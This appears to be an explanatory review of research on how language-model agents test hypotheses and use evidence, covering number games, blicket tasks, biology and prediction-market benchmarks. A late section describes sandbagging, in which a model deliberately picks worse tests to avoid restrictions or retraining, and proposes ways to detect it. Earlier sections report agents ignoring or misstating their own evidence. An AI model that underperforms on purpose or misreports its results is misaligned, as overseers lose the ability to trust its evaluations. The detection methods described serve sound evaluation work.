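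The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates don't describe current systems. The rates come from 626 transcripts, not all the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, labelled the steps in each transcript as hypotheses, tests, evidence or judgements, and linked them.

A transcript counts as ignoring evidence if it contains even one result with no link to any later step. The share of such transcripts was higher in routine workflows (82%) than in investigations that required testing hypotheses (60%), and higher for Sonnet 4.5 (81%), the best performer, than for GPT-OSS-120B (35%). These odd patterns may arise because an agent that gathers more results has more chances to leave one unused.

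Three experts reviewed 25 transcripts and agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links. This suggests that the links Sonnet 4.5 drew are mostly right, but a finding of ignored evidence depends on the links it left out, and it was told to omit any it was unsure about. The paper's revision rates are also inconsistent, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. A table in the appendix gives 41% for Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for GPT-4o, while the text of the same appendix gives 4% and 1%.

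The failure does happen, though. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. It wrote that the compound wasn't an isopropyl ester, then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

Other work describes similar lapses. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of 100 real research tasks, reports that agents often judged a result correctly but did not act on it. *Position* (2026), a paper about AI scientists in particle physics, describes an agent that used evidence to reject a false claim planted in its instructions. The agent then defended its choice of measure with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

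Transcripts are also limited because an agent may change its mind without writing it down. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, applied similar labels to GPT-5.5 in materials research. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on explicit changes of belief. They then gave it a registry that stores a probability for each hypothesis and allows changes only when the agent attaches evidence. With the registry, the next kind of step after evidence was a change of belief 78% of the time. The experiment shows how to make changes of belief visible enough to score, but it had only three runs in each condition and doesn't show that the agent's reasoning improved.

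### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

An agent may produce a careful-looking analysis without basing its answer on it. Zhang and Li (2026) point out in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that a single run can't show whether this happened, because two agents could behave identically on the original data and differently if the data changed. A tester has to change the data to find out.

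Zhang and Li took 18 multiple-choice questions in single-cell biology, each with a dataset, and edited the data in three ways. One version only shuffled the data and renamed identifiers. A second removed the evidence for the correct answer, and a third altered the data to support a different option. They checked every edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance.

One question is which gene marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. When the researchers deleted that gene from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full credit.

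Across the questions, three Claude models answered 95% correctly with the data and 83% without it. After the researchers removed the evidence, the models said the question couldn't be answered from the data in only 35% of runs, and usually gave the original answer even then. When the researchers reversed the evidence instead, the models switched to the newly supported option in 61% of runs. Shuffling the data changed answers no more often than rerunning the original did, so the switches were not just random variation.

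The researchers combine these results in a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a correct answer only if it also changes its answer or reports the gap when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed. The Claude models scored 41% overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate of them on the original data but had the highest score, at 56%, while Sonnet 5, which answered every question correctly, scored 31%.

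Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. If a dataset contradicts well-established biology, a labelling error may be more likely than a discovery, and an agent with a strong prior should need more evidence to change its mind. Eliminating the other options can also be sound reasoning. But in most of the runs where the agent kept the original answer after a reversal, it never mentioned any conflict.

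Hiding the gene names on ten questions cut the models' accuracy without data from 87% to 27%, but barely changed their accuracy with data. It also raised the share of runs in which they followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. At least on these questions, the models could analyse the data even when the names were visible, but they often relied on prior knowledge instead.

Grading can make the problem worse. The benchmark's official scoring and the AI judges both used the original answer key, so a run that followed the reversed evidence usually scored lower than one that ignored it. When Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough, the judges usually gave the run that followed the evidence the higher score.

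Their test measures how agents use evidence but not how they choose experiments, because every agent receives a dataset that someone else selected. A benchmark builder could extend it to a simulated investigation by pausing the simulation just before a decisive result arrives. One copy of the agent would then receive the true result, and another would receive a result that favours the rival hypothesis equally strongly. If both copies reached the same conclusion, the agent had chosen an experiment that could discriminate between the hypotheses but had not used its result.

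## Whether models try to refute their own hypotheses

An agent that follows its evidence can still keep a wrong hypothesis if it runs only tests that the hypothesis is bound to pass. This fault differs from ignoring evidence, which agents often did in long research runs. Psychologists have studied this one-sided testing in people since 1960, using games small enough for a tester to check every move, and researchers now give the same games to language models.

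### Wason's number game

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, giving a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

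Suppose a model plays this game and guesses that each number is 2 more than the last. A confirming test would be 10, 12, 14. The answer is yes under both the guess and the true rule, so the model can't tell them apart. A disconfirming test would be 1, 2, 3, which doesn't go up by 2. The answer is still yes, which proves the guess wrong. Some disconfirming tests don't reveal the error. For example, 6, 4, 2 doesn't fit the guess either, but the answer is no, as the guess predicts.

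Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had proposed eight sets on average, and their ratio of sets that went against their stated ideas to sets that agreed with them averaged 1.79. The 22 who first announced a wrong rule had averaged fewer than four sets and a ratio of 0.24. Eventually 21 of the 29 students found the rule, but 15 of those needed Wason to tell them that an earlier answer was wrong, and scientists have nobody to do that for them. Even then, one man who was told that his rule of regular steps was wrong immediately announced the same rule in longer words.

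### When a confirming test is the right one

When people test a guess, they mostly run positive tests, which check cases that should fit the guess, rather than negative tests, which check cases that shouldn't. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this the positive test strategy and argued that psychologists had misread it. A test's value depends on how likely it is to prove the guess wrong, which in turn depends on how the guess relates to the true rule.

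The table shows four tests of the guess "goes up by 2" under two possible rules.

| Test | Kind of test | If the rule is "increasing numbers" | If the rule is "consecutive even numbers, increasing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | Positive | Yes: no refutation | Yes: no refutation |
| 1, 3, 5 | Positive | Yes: no refutation | No: refutes the guess |
| 1, 2, 3 | Negative | Yes: refutes the guess | No: no refutation |
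| 6, 4, 2 | Negative | No: no refutation | No: no refutation |

Positive tests can't refute the guess under the first rule, because the guess is too narrow. They are the only tests that can refute it under the second rule, where it is too broad. If the guess and the rule only partly overlap, as they would if the rule were "three even numbers", either kind of test can refute the guess.

An investigator doesn't know which situation applies, but positive tests are often more likely to refute a wrong guess. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file in 2% of sessions, and an investigator guesses that this happens in exactly the sessions that the software has condensed, which are also 2% of the total. If the agent deletes the wrong file in only half of the condensed sessions, checking a condensed session refutes the guess half the time. The remaining deletions happen in uncondensed sessions that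 make up 1% of all sessions, so checking an uncondensed session refutes the guess only about once in 98 tries. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests have this advantage whenever the guess covers about as many cases as the rule and both cover less than half of all cases. Wason's game is different because the obvious guess covers far fewer cases than the rule.

The share of positive tests is a fair measure of poor testing only when guesses tend to be too narrow. Even then, a low share doesn't require skill. Suppose the guess is "numbers that go up by 2" and the true rule is "increasing numbers". A random set of three whole numbers from −99 to 100 fits the guess about once in 40,000 times, so a program that tested random sets would have a far lower share of positive tests than any student. It would still need about six tests on average to refute the guess, because only one random set in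 six is increasing.

### How models play

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a version of the number game. Three were run both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before answering, giving eleven versions in all. Each played 80 games. The starting numbers always fitted at least four rules. The numbers 97, 67 and 37, for example, are all prime, positive and in descending order. The model stated a guess before each of its 45 tests, and a program checked whether the test fitted that guess.

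All eleven models ran more positive tests than negative ones. Their ratios of negative to positive tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so between 12% and 42% of their tests went against the current guess. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

The ratio is not a general measure of skill, however. Turning on reasoning raised the success rates of all three Qwen3 models while lowering their ratios. Qwen3-14B's success rate, for instance, rose from 23% to 34% as its ratio fell from 0.72 to 0.19. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point but reply that the hidden rules they use are generally broad. But some are narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and a positive test can refute a guess that is broader than the rule.

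*FalsifyBench* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses a game designed around this problem. The player sees three items from a narrow category, such as three vertebrates, and has to find a broader one, such as "animal". First guesses therefore tend to be too narrow. Twelve models played 100 games each, with up to 20 turns to test items or guess the category. Each model also judged its own games, but judging errors had no clear effect on which models won.

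GPT-5.2-Chat did best, winning 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Among the models without reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and no model won more than 41% of games. Reasoning alone was not enough, since the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano won only 12%. According to the statistical model that Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted to all 1,200 games, a typical model would win about 88% of games if none of its tests were positive and 10% if all of them were. Some of this correlation may arise because models that are already struggling fall back on positive tests.

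They also compared each guess with the hidden category to find the share of tests that actually refuted a guess. This ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B still won fewer games than GPT-5.2-Chat, which refuted its guesses in 50% of tests, so a player also needs a good idea of what to try next. In lost games, the stronger models often turned to guesses about spelling, such as that all the items started with the same letter.

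An earlier pilot, *Numberwang*, from about January 2025, gave 11 models ten rules about lists of integers. The models could test five lists per round for up to 19 rounds. On average they found 11% of the rules, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four of the ten. The prompt warned against confirmation bias, but the models still didn't consistently try to refute their guesses. Some added special cases to a failing rule instead of dropping it, as Wason's student did. About a quarter of the attempts failed because the model's output had the wrong format. The experimenters limited how much they tried to improve performance because they worried about advancing this capability.

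### The blicket detector

In another game, the player puts objects on a machine that switches on when the right ones, which psychologists call blickets, are present. The player has to work out which objects are blickets and whether any one of them is enough or all are needed. The "any" rule is easier to discover, because an object that switches the machine on by itself must be a blicket. If a pair switches it on, the player still has to test each object separately.

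Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave this game, with four objects, to 102 adults and six models. Under the "any" rule, 94% of the adults found both the objects and the rule, and GPT-5 did so in all 24 of its games. Under the "all" rule, 67% of the adults succeeded, while GPT-5 succeeded in 22 of 24 games and the other models in between 1 and 15. In the "all" games they solved, GPT-5 used about 10 tests and the adults about 11.

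Samiei and colleagues conclude that the models still lag behind the top human explorers, but they define that group as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten its accuracy. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, but its 24 games were six arrangements played four times each, which is weaker evidence than 24 different arrangements would be.

The comparison with children is less direct because the children ran no tests of their own. In earlier studies, where everyone watched fixed demonstrations, young children recognised the "all" rule more readily than adults did. Samiei and colleagues compare the adults in their own study with children from a 2017 study of this kind.

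In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five experiment freely with three objects. The children usually got the machine to work within 25 seconds but went on testing for minutes. They ran 9 to 15 tests on average but tried only four or five different combinations, often changing the order of the objects. If the machine is reliable and order doesn't matter, the repeats give no information. The researchers suggest the children may have been considering other possibilities.

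Such repeats would have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026). The model solved every standard game. When the researchers changed the rule without warning after the machine had switched on three times, it gave the right answer in 96 of 110 games. In 12 of its 14 failures, it answered without running another test that could have revealed the change. It had no particular reason to expect a change, so these failures reflect stopping early more than faulty reasoning.

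### Which remedies carry over

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on research with people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and test a case with the opposite feature. "Dual goal" tells it to find two rules, one for the cases that fit and one for those that don't. A positive test of one rule is then a negative test of the other, so the model can test cases outside its original guess without giving up its habit of positive testing. The table gives average success rates calculated from their results.

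| Game and mode | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Numbers, without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Blickets, with reasoning | 52% | 62% | Not tested |
| Blickets, without reasoning | 45% | 44% | Not tested |

The paper's main improvement, from 42% to 56%, therefore applies only to models with reasoning turned on. Without reasoning, a model may run more negative tests without succeeding more often. In the blicket game, Qwen3-32B without reasoning increased its ratio from 1.00 to 1.33, but its success rate fell from 64% to 56%.

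The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests proposed under the "opposites" prompt, to get them to propose similar tests without it. This raised success in the number game to about the level reached with the prompt. The fine-tuned models also did better at blickets, though the prompt helped more there.

The training also seemed to help with competition mathematics, where the models could try again up to five times after learning that an answer was wrong. Qwen3-8B's final score on the AIME 2025 problems rose from 33% to 60%, while Qwen3-32B's gains were too small to distinguish from chance. But the trained models were compared with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on ordinary tests, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training on written reasoning rather than from learning to seek refutation.

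### What information gain leaves out

Expected information gain can rank the tests in Wason's game if the scorer lists the right rules. If "goes up by 2" and "increasing numbers" are equally likely, testing 1, 2, 3 gives 1 bit, while testing 10, 12, 14 or 6, 4, 2 gives none. But if a model is certain of its only guess, every test gives zero bits by the model's own probabilities, so every choice has zero regret. This problem is visible in the games because the tester records the model's guess before each test and knows a rule that the model hasn't considered.

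The value of a test can also depend on who chose it. Samiei and colleagues had a second group of adults watch the first group's tests and results. Under the "all" rule, the watchers identified the right objects 45% of the time, compared with 69% for the people who had chosen the tests. Both groups had the same evidence, so they would get the same information score.

A benchmark builder can use these games to measure something that information gain doesn't, but should include rules narrower than the obvious guess as well as broader ones. Otherwise a model could do well by always running negative tests. The share of tests that refute a wrong guess is a better score than the share of negative tests, because it works for both kinds of rule.

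On these results, the strongest models no longer have a general preference for confirming tests. Nearly three quarters of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were negative, though in the games it lost, only half were. OpenAI has since replaced that model, and the examples from newer models in simulated worlds are mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 made only measurements that its wrong law was bound to pass, while GPT-6 Astra designed a collision to decide between two hypotheses. These are single runs, so they can't show how often either model tests its guesses properly.

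## Real data and questions about future events

Simulated worlds and number games have answers that somebody made up. To test design skill on real questions, a tester can take experiments that scientists have already run, hide the results, and reveal each one when the model requests it. A tester can also have the model name a future event worth watching, wait for the event, and measure how much it changes people's beliefs.

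In both cases the tester sees only one outcome of each experiment, but expected information gain depends on the probabilities of all possible outcomes. The tester has to get those probabilities from another source, such as a trained model or a betting market, and errors in that source lead to errors in the score.

### Hidden results from biology

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio from three public collections of biological data. It has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them. Each hypothesis concerns whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells, whether such cells need a particular gene to grow, or whether a genetic variant is associated with a trait. A real measurement, hidden from the model, shows whether the hypothesis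 is true. One hypothesis is that the melanoma drug encorafenib increases the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a stomach cancer line. The drug's effects on the same gene in other cells are relevant but conflicting, since activity fell in a lung cancer line and rose in a skin cancer line.

To test experiment choice, the researchers took 512 test hypotheses from each collection, with a pool of 16 experiments per hypothesis, and hid all the results. A policy picks an experiment, receives its result and picks again. The simplest of the four policies picks at random. Another asks a language model which result would most change its belief. The other two compute the expected information gain of every experiment and pick the experiment with the highest value.

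The computation relies on Ibis0, a group of models that the researchers trained on the benchmark, starting from the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. One of them, the classifier, reads a hypothesis with any available results and outputs a probability. For each candidate experiment, the procedure is:

1. The classifier estimates the probability that the experiment will come out positive.
2. A separately trained simulator writes one plausible positive result and one plausible negative result.
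3. The classifier reads each invented result and gives a revised probability for the main hypothesis.
4. The program computes the expected information gain from the two revised probabilities, using the weights from step 1.

Suppose the classifier gives the main hypothesis a 50% probability and the experiment a 25% chance of a positive result. If a positive result would raise the hypothesis's probability to 80% and a negative one would lower it to 40%, the expected information gain is 1 − 0.25 × 0.722 − 0.75 × 0.971 = 0.091 bits. Choosing the first experiment from a pool of 16 takes 48 calls to the classifier and 32 to the simulator. The other computed policy uses real results from the training data instead of simulated ones.

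The first choice gained 0.155 bits on average with the simulator and 0.131 with real training results. No directly prompted model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, gained more than 0.062, and random choice gained 0.023. Random choice is a weak baseline here because the designers aimed to fill about 40% of each pool with unrelated experiments. If those experiments gave no information, choosing at random from the rest would gain about 0.038 bits.

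### Calibration and over-reaction

Igoe and colleagues also asked models for the probability that each hypothesis was true, given between 2 and 16 results. They graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table also gives the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a random true hypothesis than to a random false one.

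| Model | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling | Rates true above false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 75% |
| Ibis0, stating a probability without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 77% |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 82% |

The two general-purpose models were fairly good at telling true hypotheses from false ones, but their probabilities were too low, so they did worse than someone who always says 50%. This may have been a sensible mistake, because only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene-dependency measurements in the source data are positive. The designers balanced the test so that half the hypotheses are true, and the standard prompt doesn't mention this. Opus 5's stated probabilities were off by more than 30 percentage points on average in those two collections, but by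 only 8 points for the genetic variants, where the source catalogue consists mainly of positive findings.

Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly but made them worse at ranking hypotheses. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a formula fitted to known answers worked better, closing about 70% of the gap in Brier score between Opus 5 and the classifier. A tester can't do this in a field where no answers are known yet. Training only partly solves this problem. A classifier trained on two collections and tested on the third kept much of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true from false.

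Every model also over-reacted to individual results. The researchers compared the weight of evidence that a model gave each result with the weight that the true answers justified. If the updates were the right size, the slope relating the two would be 1. It ranged from 0.13 for the original Qwen3 without reasoning to 0.89 for the Ibis0 model that states a probability without reasoning. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of only 0.41. When it doubled the odds on a hypothesis, the true answers justified multiplying them by only about 1.3. (Random variation between answers exaggerates the over-reaction of the other models, but the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input.)

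The classifier was also inconsistent when it was given a supporting result and an equally strong contrary result together. Its response differed by 1.4 bits from the sum of its responses to each result alone, compared with less than 0.2 bits for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What "2.5 times" measures

The paper's headline result is that Ibis0 extracts about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as the best frontier model (0.155 versus 0.062). "Information" here means the fall in the classifier's entropy, and the winning policy picks experiments by using the same classifier to predict that fall. Opus 5 had to pick the experiment that would most change its own belief, so it lost points wherever its view of the evidence differed from the classifier's, even if its view was better.

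A fall in entropy isn't necessarily progress towards the truth. If the classifier moves from 50% to 90% after a result, its entropy falls by 0.531 bits. But if it is over-reacting by its average amount, the justified probability is only about 71%, and the justified fall is 0.13 bits. A policy that picks the experiments with the largest predicted falls in entropy will tend to pick the ones to which the classifier over-reacts most.

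The classifier also always saw at least two results in training, but the headline figure comes from the change between no results and one.

Because the true answers are known, a tester can score each choice with

log₂(probability of the true answer after the result ÷ probability before it).

This score averages to the expected information gain if the scoring model's updates are calibrated, and penalises false certainty if they aren't. In the example, the move to 90% scores +0.85 bits when the hypothesis is true and −2.32 when it is false. The hypothesis is true 71% of the time, so the average is about −0.07 bits, which means the update made the model's estimate slightly worse on average.

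Igoe and colleagues did report something closer to this, the average probability that the classifier gave to the true answer as results came in. The simulator policy reached a given average probability with 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice, but it was only slightly ahead of Opus 5. On the drug data, the computed policies and the best frontier model were statistically tied even on information gain.

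The advantage was largest for the genetic variants and the gene-dependency tests. More than half of the test hypotheses about genetic variants, and 92.5% of all the associations in that collection, had appeared as evidence in the training data, so the classifier had probably seen many of the "hidden" results. Removing the overlapping test hypotheses barely changed the Brier scores, but that check covers only the forecasts, not the choice of experiments.

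The figure of 2.5 times therefore fairly describes how much faster the policy reduces one model's uncertainty, but it is a poor estimate of how much faster a scientist using the policy would find the truth. The better-supported finding is that giving good probabilities and choosing good experiments are separate abilities. When the researchers directly asked the best-calibrated Ibis0 model which experiment to run, it did no better than the other prompted models, so the improvement came from the calculation. None of the policies applied the calculation to Opus 5's probabilities, so it remains unclear how much a general-purpose model would gain from it.

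### Questions scored by a betting market

CruxBench uses prediction markets instead of a trained scorer. In these markets, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from the market Polymarket, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, they chose a period of up to 30 days and gave the model up to ten news articles published before that period. The model then wrote one yes/no question, called a crux, that should be settled within the period and change beliefs about the main question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later searched the news to find the answer and when it became known. People who checked a sample agreed with it in 92.6% of cases.

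The score compares the average market price over the 24 hours before that time (p) with the average over the 24 hours after it (p′):

score = p′ log₂(p′ ÷ p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′) ÷ (1 − p)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one. Only one answer to each crux ever occurs, so if police make an arrest, nobody can observe what the price would have been without one. The table shows why the score still works on average. Suppose the main question stands at 20%, and the crux has a 25% chance of a "yes".

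| Answer to the crux | Probability | New price | Fall in entropy (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 50% | −0.278 | 0.322 |
| No | 75% | 10% | 0.253 | 0.053 |
| Average | | 20% | 0.120 | 0.120 |

Expected information gain is defined as the average fall in entropy. The score differs from the fall in entropy by (p′ − p) × log₂[p ÷ (1 − p)], and this term averages to zero because the current price equals the average of the prices it may move to. If traders expected the price to rise, they would buy now and it would rise at once. Dai and colleagues checked this on 2,088 price changes and found that the later price closely matched the earlier one on average.

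The fall in entropy could also have served as the score, since it has the same average. But it is negative whenever news makes the market's forecast less certain, and it usually varies more. In the example, its standard deviation is about twice that of the score. With either measure, a single crux's score is weak evidence of its quality, because it reflects only the answer that happened to occur. Estimating how informative a model's cruxes are requires averaging its scores over many questions.

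Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models with an average of 0.016 bits, the score for a market that moves from 50% to about 57%. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.014, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.013, and the other five scored between 0.009 and 0.012. A crux settled at a random hour would score 0.007, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. Picking the hour of the largest price movement in hindsight would score 0.129, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 71%.

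The scores distinguish the models only weakly, although they did rise with general capability. Only the top three models beat random timing at the 5% level, and two of those results would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight models. Hindsight isn't a fair upper limit, since nobody could have foreseen many of those movements, and the largest of several hundred price changes is partly noise. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Because the test uses past events, it can't include a model whose training data might contain the answers, so testing current models would mean waiting for new events.

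### The Louvre jewels

Traders in one market bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would publicly identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by the same date. On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the price rose from about 24% to 43%. Opus 4.6's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already knew about the arrests, so DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits.

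When the models wrote their questions, the two cruxes were about equally informative, provided an arrest was likely to lead to charges. DeepSeek's crux scored almost nothing because the score starts from the price just before the answer is known, and most of the information had come out by then. Dai and colleagues conclude that a model has to choose the right criterion as well as the right event, which is true if the aim is to get the news early.

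The same thing happens to a crux about an event that never occurs. In 64.2% of cases the answer was "no" because the deadline passed without the event. Traders had weeks to notice that nothing was happening, while the score measures only the movement around the last day. Measuring from the day the model wrote the crux would capture the whole change, but also the effects of a month of unrelated news.

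Unrelated news is a problem even over two days, because the whole price movement counts towards the crux's score. For example, one market was on whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. The group was in a contract dispute with its label, and on 12 November news broke that it would return. GPT-5.4 had asked whether the two sides would announce talks about restarting the group, and Llama-3.3-70B had asked whether the members would make any public statement about their plans. Both scored 0.502 bits, although the answer to Llama's crux alone would have given a forecaster much less information than the answer to GPT-5.4's, since it would also have been "yes" if the members had said they were quitting.

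Random price movements don't cancel out, because the score can't be negative and each one adds to it. The comparison with random timing therefore matters more than the comparison with zero. It is still imperfect, because cruxes tend to be settled on days with a lot of news, when prices also move for other reasons.

A second test by Dai and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They gave three other models the answer to each crux at the start of the period and asked them to forecast the main question. With the answers to Opus 4.6's cruxes, the forecasters' Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes helped only modestly, although the model ranked third on market movements. The researchers read its high-scoring cruxes and found that many were about announcements and statements of intent, which can move a price without revealing much about the final outcome. A benchmark builder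 would do well to report both tests.

CruxBench covers only part of design skill, in any case. The model chooses what to watch, but can't run a controlled experiment.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning research offers a compromise between using old data and waiting for future events, since a tester can run a proposed experiment within hours or days. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that one training run of a small language model takes about 45 hours on a high-end chip. Running the 25,600 experiments they needed as feedback would have cost over $16 million.

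Instead, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol read the records of 100 real training runs and predict how much each newly proposed change would improve a model. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes that GPT-6 Sol rated highly.

Early in that training, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time on new tasks. As Qwen learned to produce proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highly, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than guessing. In one case, GPT-6 Sol predicted that a change to the training procedure would help, but it did harm. Among proposals for that family of models, the share that included the change rose from 30% to 79%.

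The remedy was to stop now and then, run the proposals with the highest predicted gains, and add the real results to the records. GPT-6 Sol's accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. After 200 real runs in total, Qwen's proposals improved ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.007 for proposals from GPT-6 Sol. When the real runs used randomly chosen proposals instead of the top-rated ones, the improvement was only 0.011.

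This is a measured example of the danger described above for Ibis0, where optimising a policy against a predictor leads it to the predictor's mistakes. Anyone who selects experiments by a model's estimate of information gain should regularly compare the predicted gains of the chosen experiments with the actual gains.

Lin and colleagues, however, measured how much a change improves a model, not how much a researcher learns from testing it. A researcher learns nothing from testing a change that is certain to help, but a run that makes the model worse may help decide between two explanations. The results are relevant to design skill only because choosing an experiment that discriminates between hypotheses involves predicting its outcome under each one. At 61–69% accuracy on pairs, the predictions are useful for screening many proposals but too unreliable to replace the experiment.

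### Choosing between two research plans

*Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests models on choices from real research. Its 248 cases come from six months of records from 26 projects in which senior researchers supervised AI agents. Each case pairs the agent's plan with an alternative based on the senior researcher's correction. The model being tested reads the project's files as they stood before the correction and chooses between the two plans.

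In one project, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming tasks. The agent assumed the model was too weak and planned to try a larger one. The senior researcher kept the small model, and an audit later found that the grading program had failed to extract the answers. A larger model could also have scored zero with the same grader, which would have looked like more evidence that the tasks were too hard. Checking the grader takes less computation than running a larger model and directly distinguishes a weak model from a faulty grader.

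GPT-6 Astra chose the corrected plan 59.5% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 63.5% at its best setting. Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 29% and 39% at medium effort, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Thirteen doctoral students and postdocs who were new to the projects and could use an AI assistant scored 73.4%. Astra did best at noticing suspicious results (72%). It was much closer to chance on planning (56%), which covers errors such as starting a costly run before basic checks or running an experiment too small to answer the question.

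All five models did better when they saw only the two plans, without the project's files, averaging 56% compared with 39%. The files contain the original agent's explanations, including the wrong ones. In the programming case, Opus 5 accepted a claim in a note that earlier checks had ruled out a grading fault. A model that takes over a long investigation may therefore accept an earlier mistake that it should test.

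The low scores don't mean that these models usually choose bad experiments, because every case begins with a plan that an AI agent proposed and a person rejected, and similar models will tend to repeat the error. Sun and colleagues also kept mainly the cases on which the models' answers varied, and they say that the scores don't estimate accuracy on research decisions in general. The benchmark always counts the corrected plan as right, although nobody ran both plans to compare them. A model that could recognise the agent's plan and always rejected it would score 100%. To prevent this, a benchmark would need cases in which the agent's plan was the better one.

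## How the way a model is asked changes its score

In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o played twenty questions about animals. It found the animal in 45% of games when it was simply prompted for each question, and in 93% when a program used GPT-4o's own estimates to calculate which question to ask. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead some readers, depending on the decision they had to make.

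### Why a score can be low

A model may choose poor tests because it lacks the skill to choose better ones, or because it has the skill but doesn't use it, for instance when nothing in the prompt suggests comparing rival hypotheses. It may also recognise the better test and deliberately choose a worse one, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining.

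Telling these explanations apart is itself a problem of finding discriminating experiments. The table gives the likely results of three.

| Test | Skill is missing | Skill is unused | Model is holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a written procedure for choosing tests | Small rise at most | Clear rise | Hard to predict |
| Change what the prompt says a high score will lead to | No change | Little change | Score moves with the consequences |
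| Fine-tune on examples of good choices | Slow rise, if any | Quick rise | Quick rise |

In Causal Discovery Bench, a written procedure got three models to run controlled experiments. This suggests that the models already had the skill but weren't using it, although a detailed enough procedure can also make up for a skill a model lacks.

To test whether stated consequences affect the score, the tester gives the model the same problems with two wordings. In one, the tester tells the model that a high score will lead to restrictions on it, and in the other, that the score will have no consequences. Suppose the model picks the best test in 40 of 100 runs when warned of restrictions and 70 of 100 when told there are no consequences. That gap is about four and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the warning might also distract the model or make it cautious, so the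 tester should check whether it also lowers scores on unrelated tasks of similar difficulty. If the model scores about the same with both wordings, it may still be holding back, since it may not believe either one.

A score below chance looks suspicious, because a model without the skill should do about as well as random guessing. But the cause can be innocent. For example, Sun and colleagues' pairs of research plans all started from AI agents' mistakes.

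### A program that chooses the question

BED-LLM shows how much leaving the whole choice to the model can lower its score. Suppose the player has to identify a famous person and already knows that the person is male and was born in the twentieth century. The program then works as follows.

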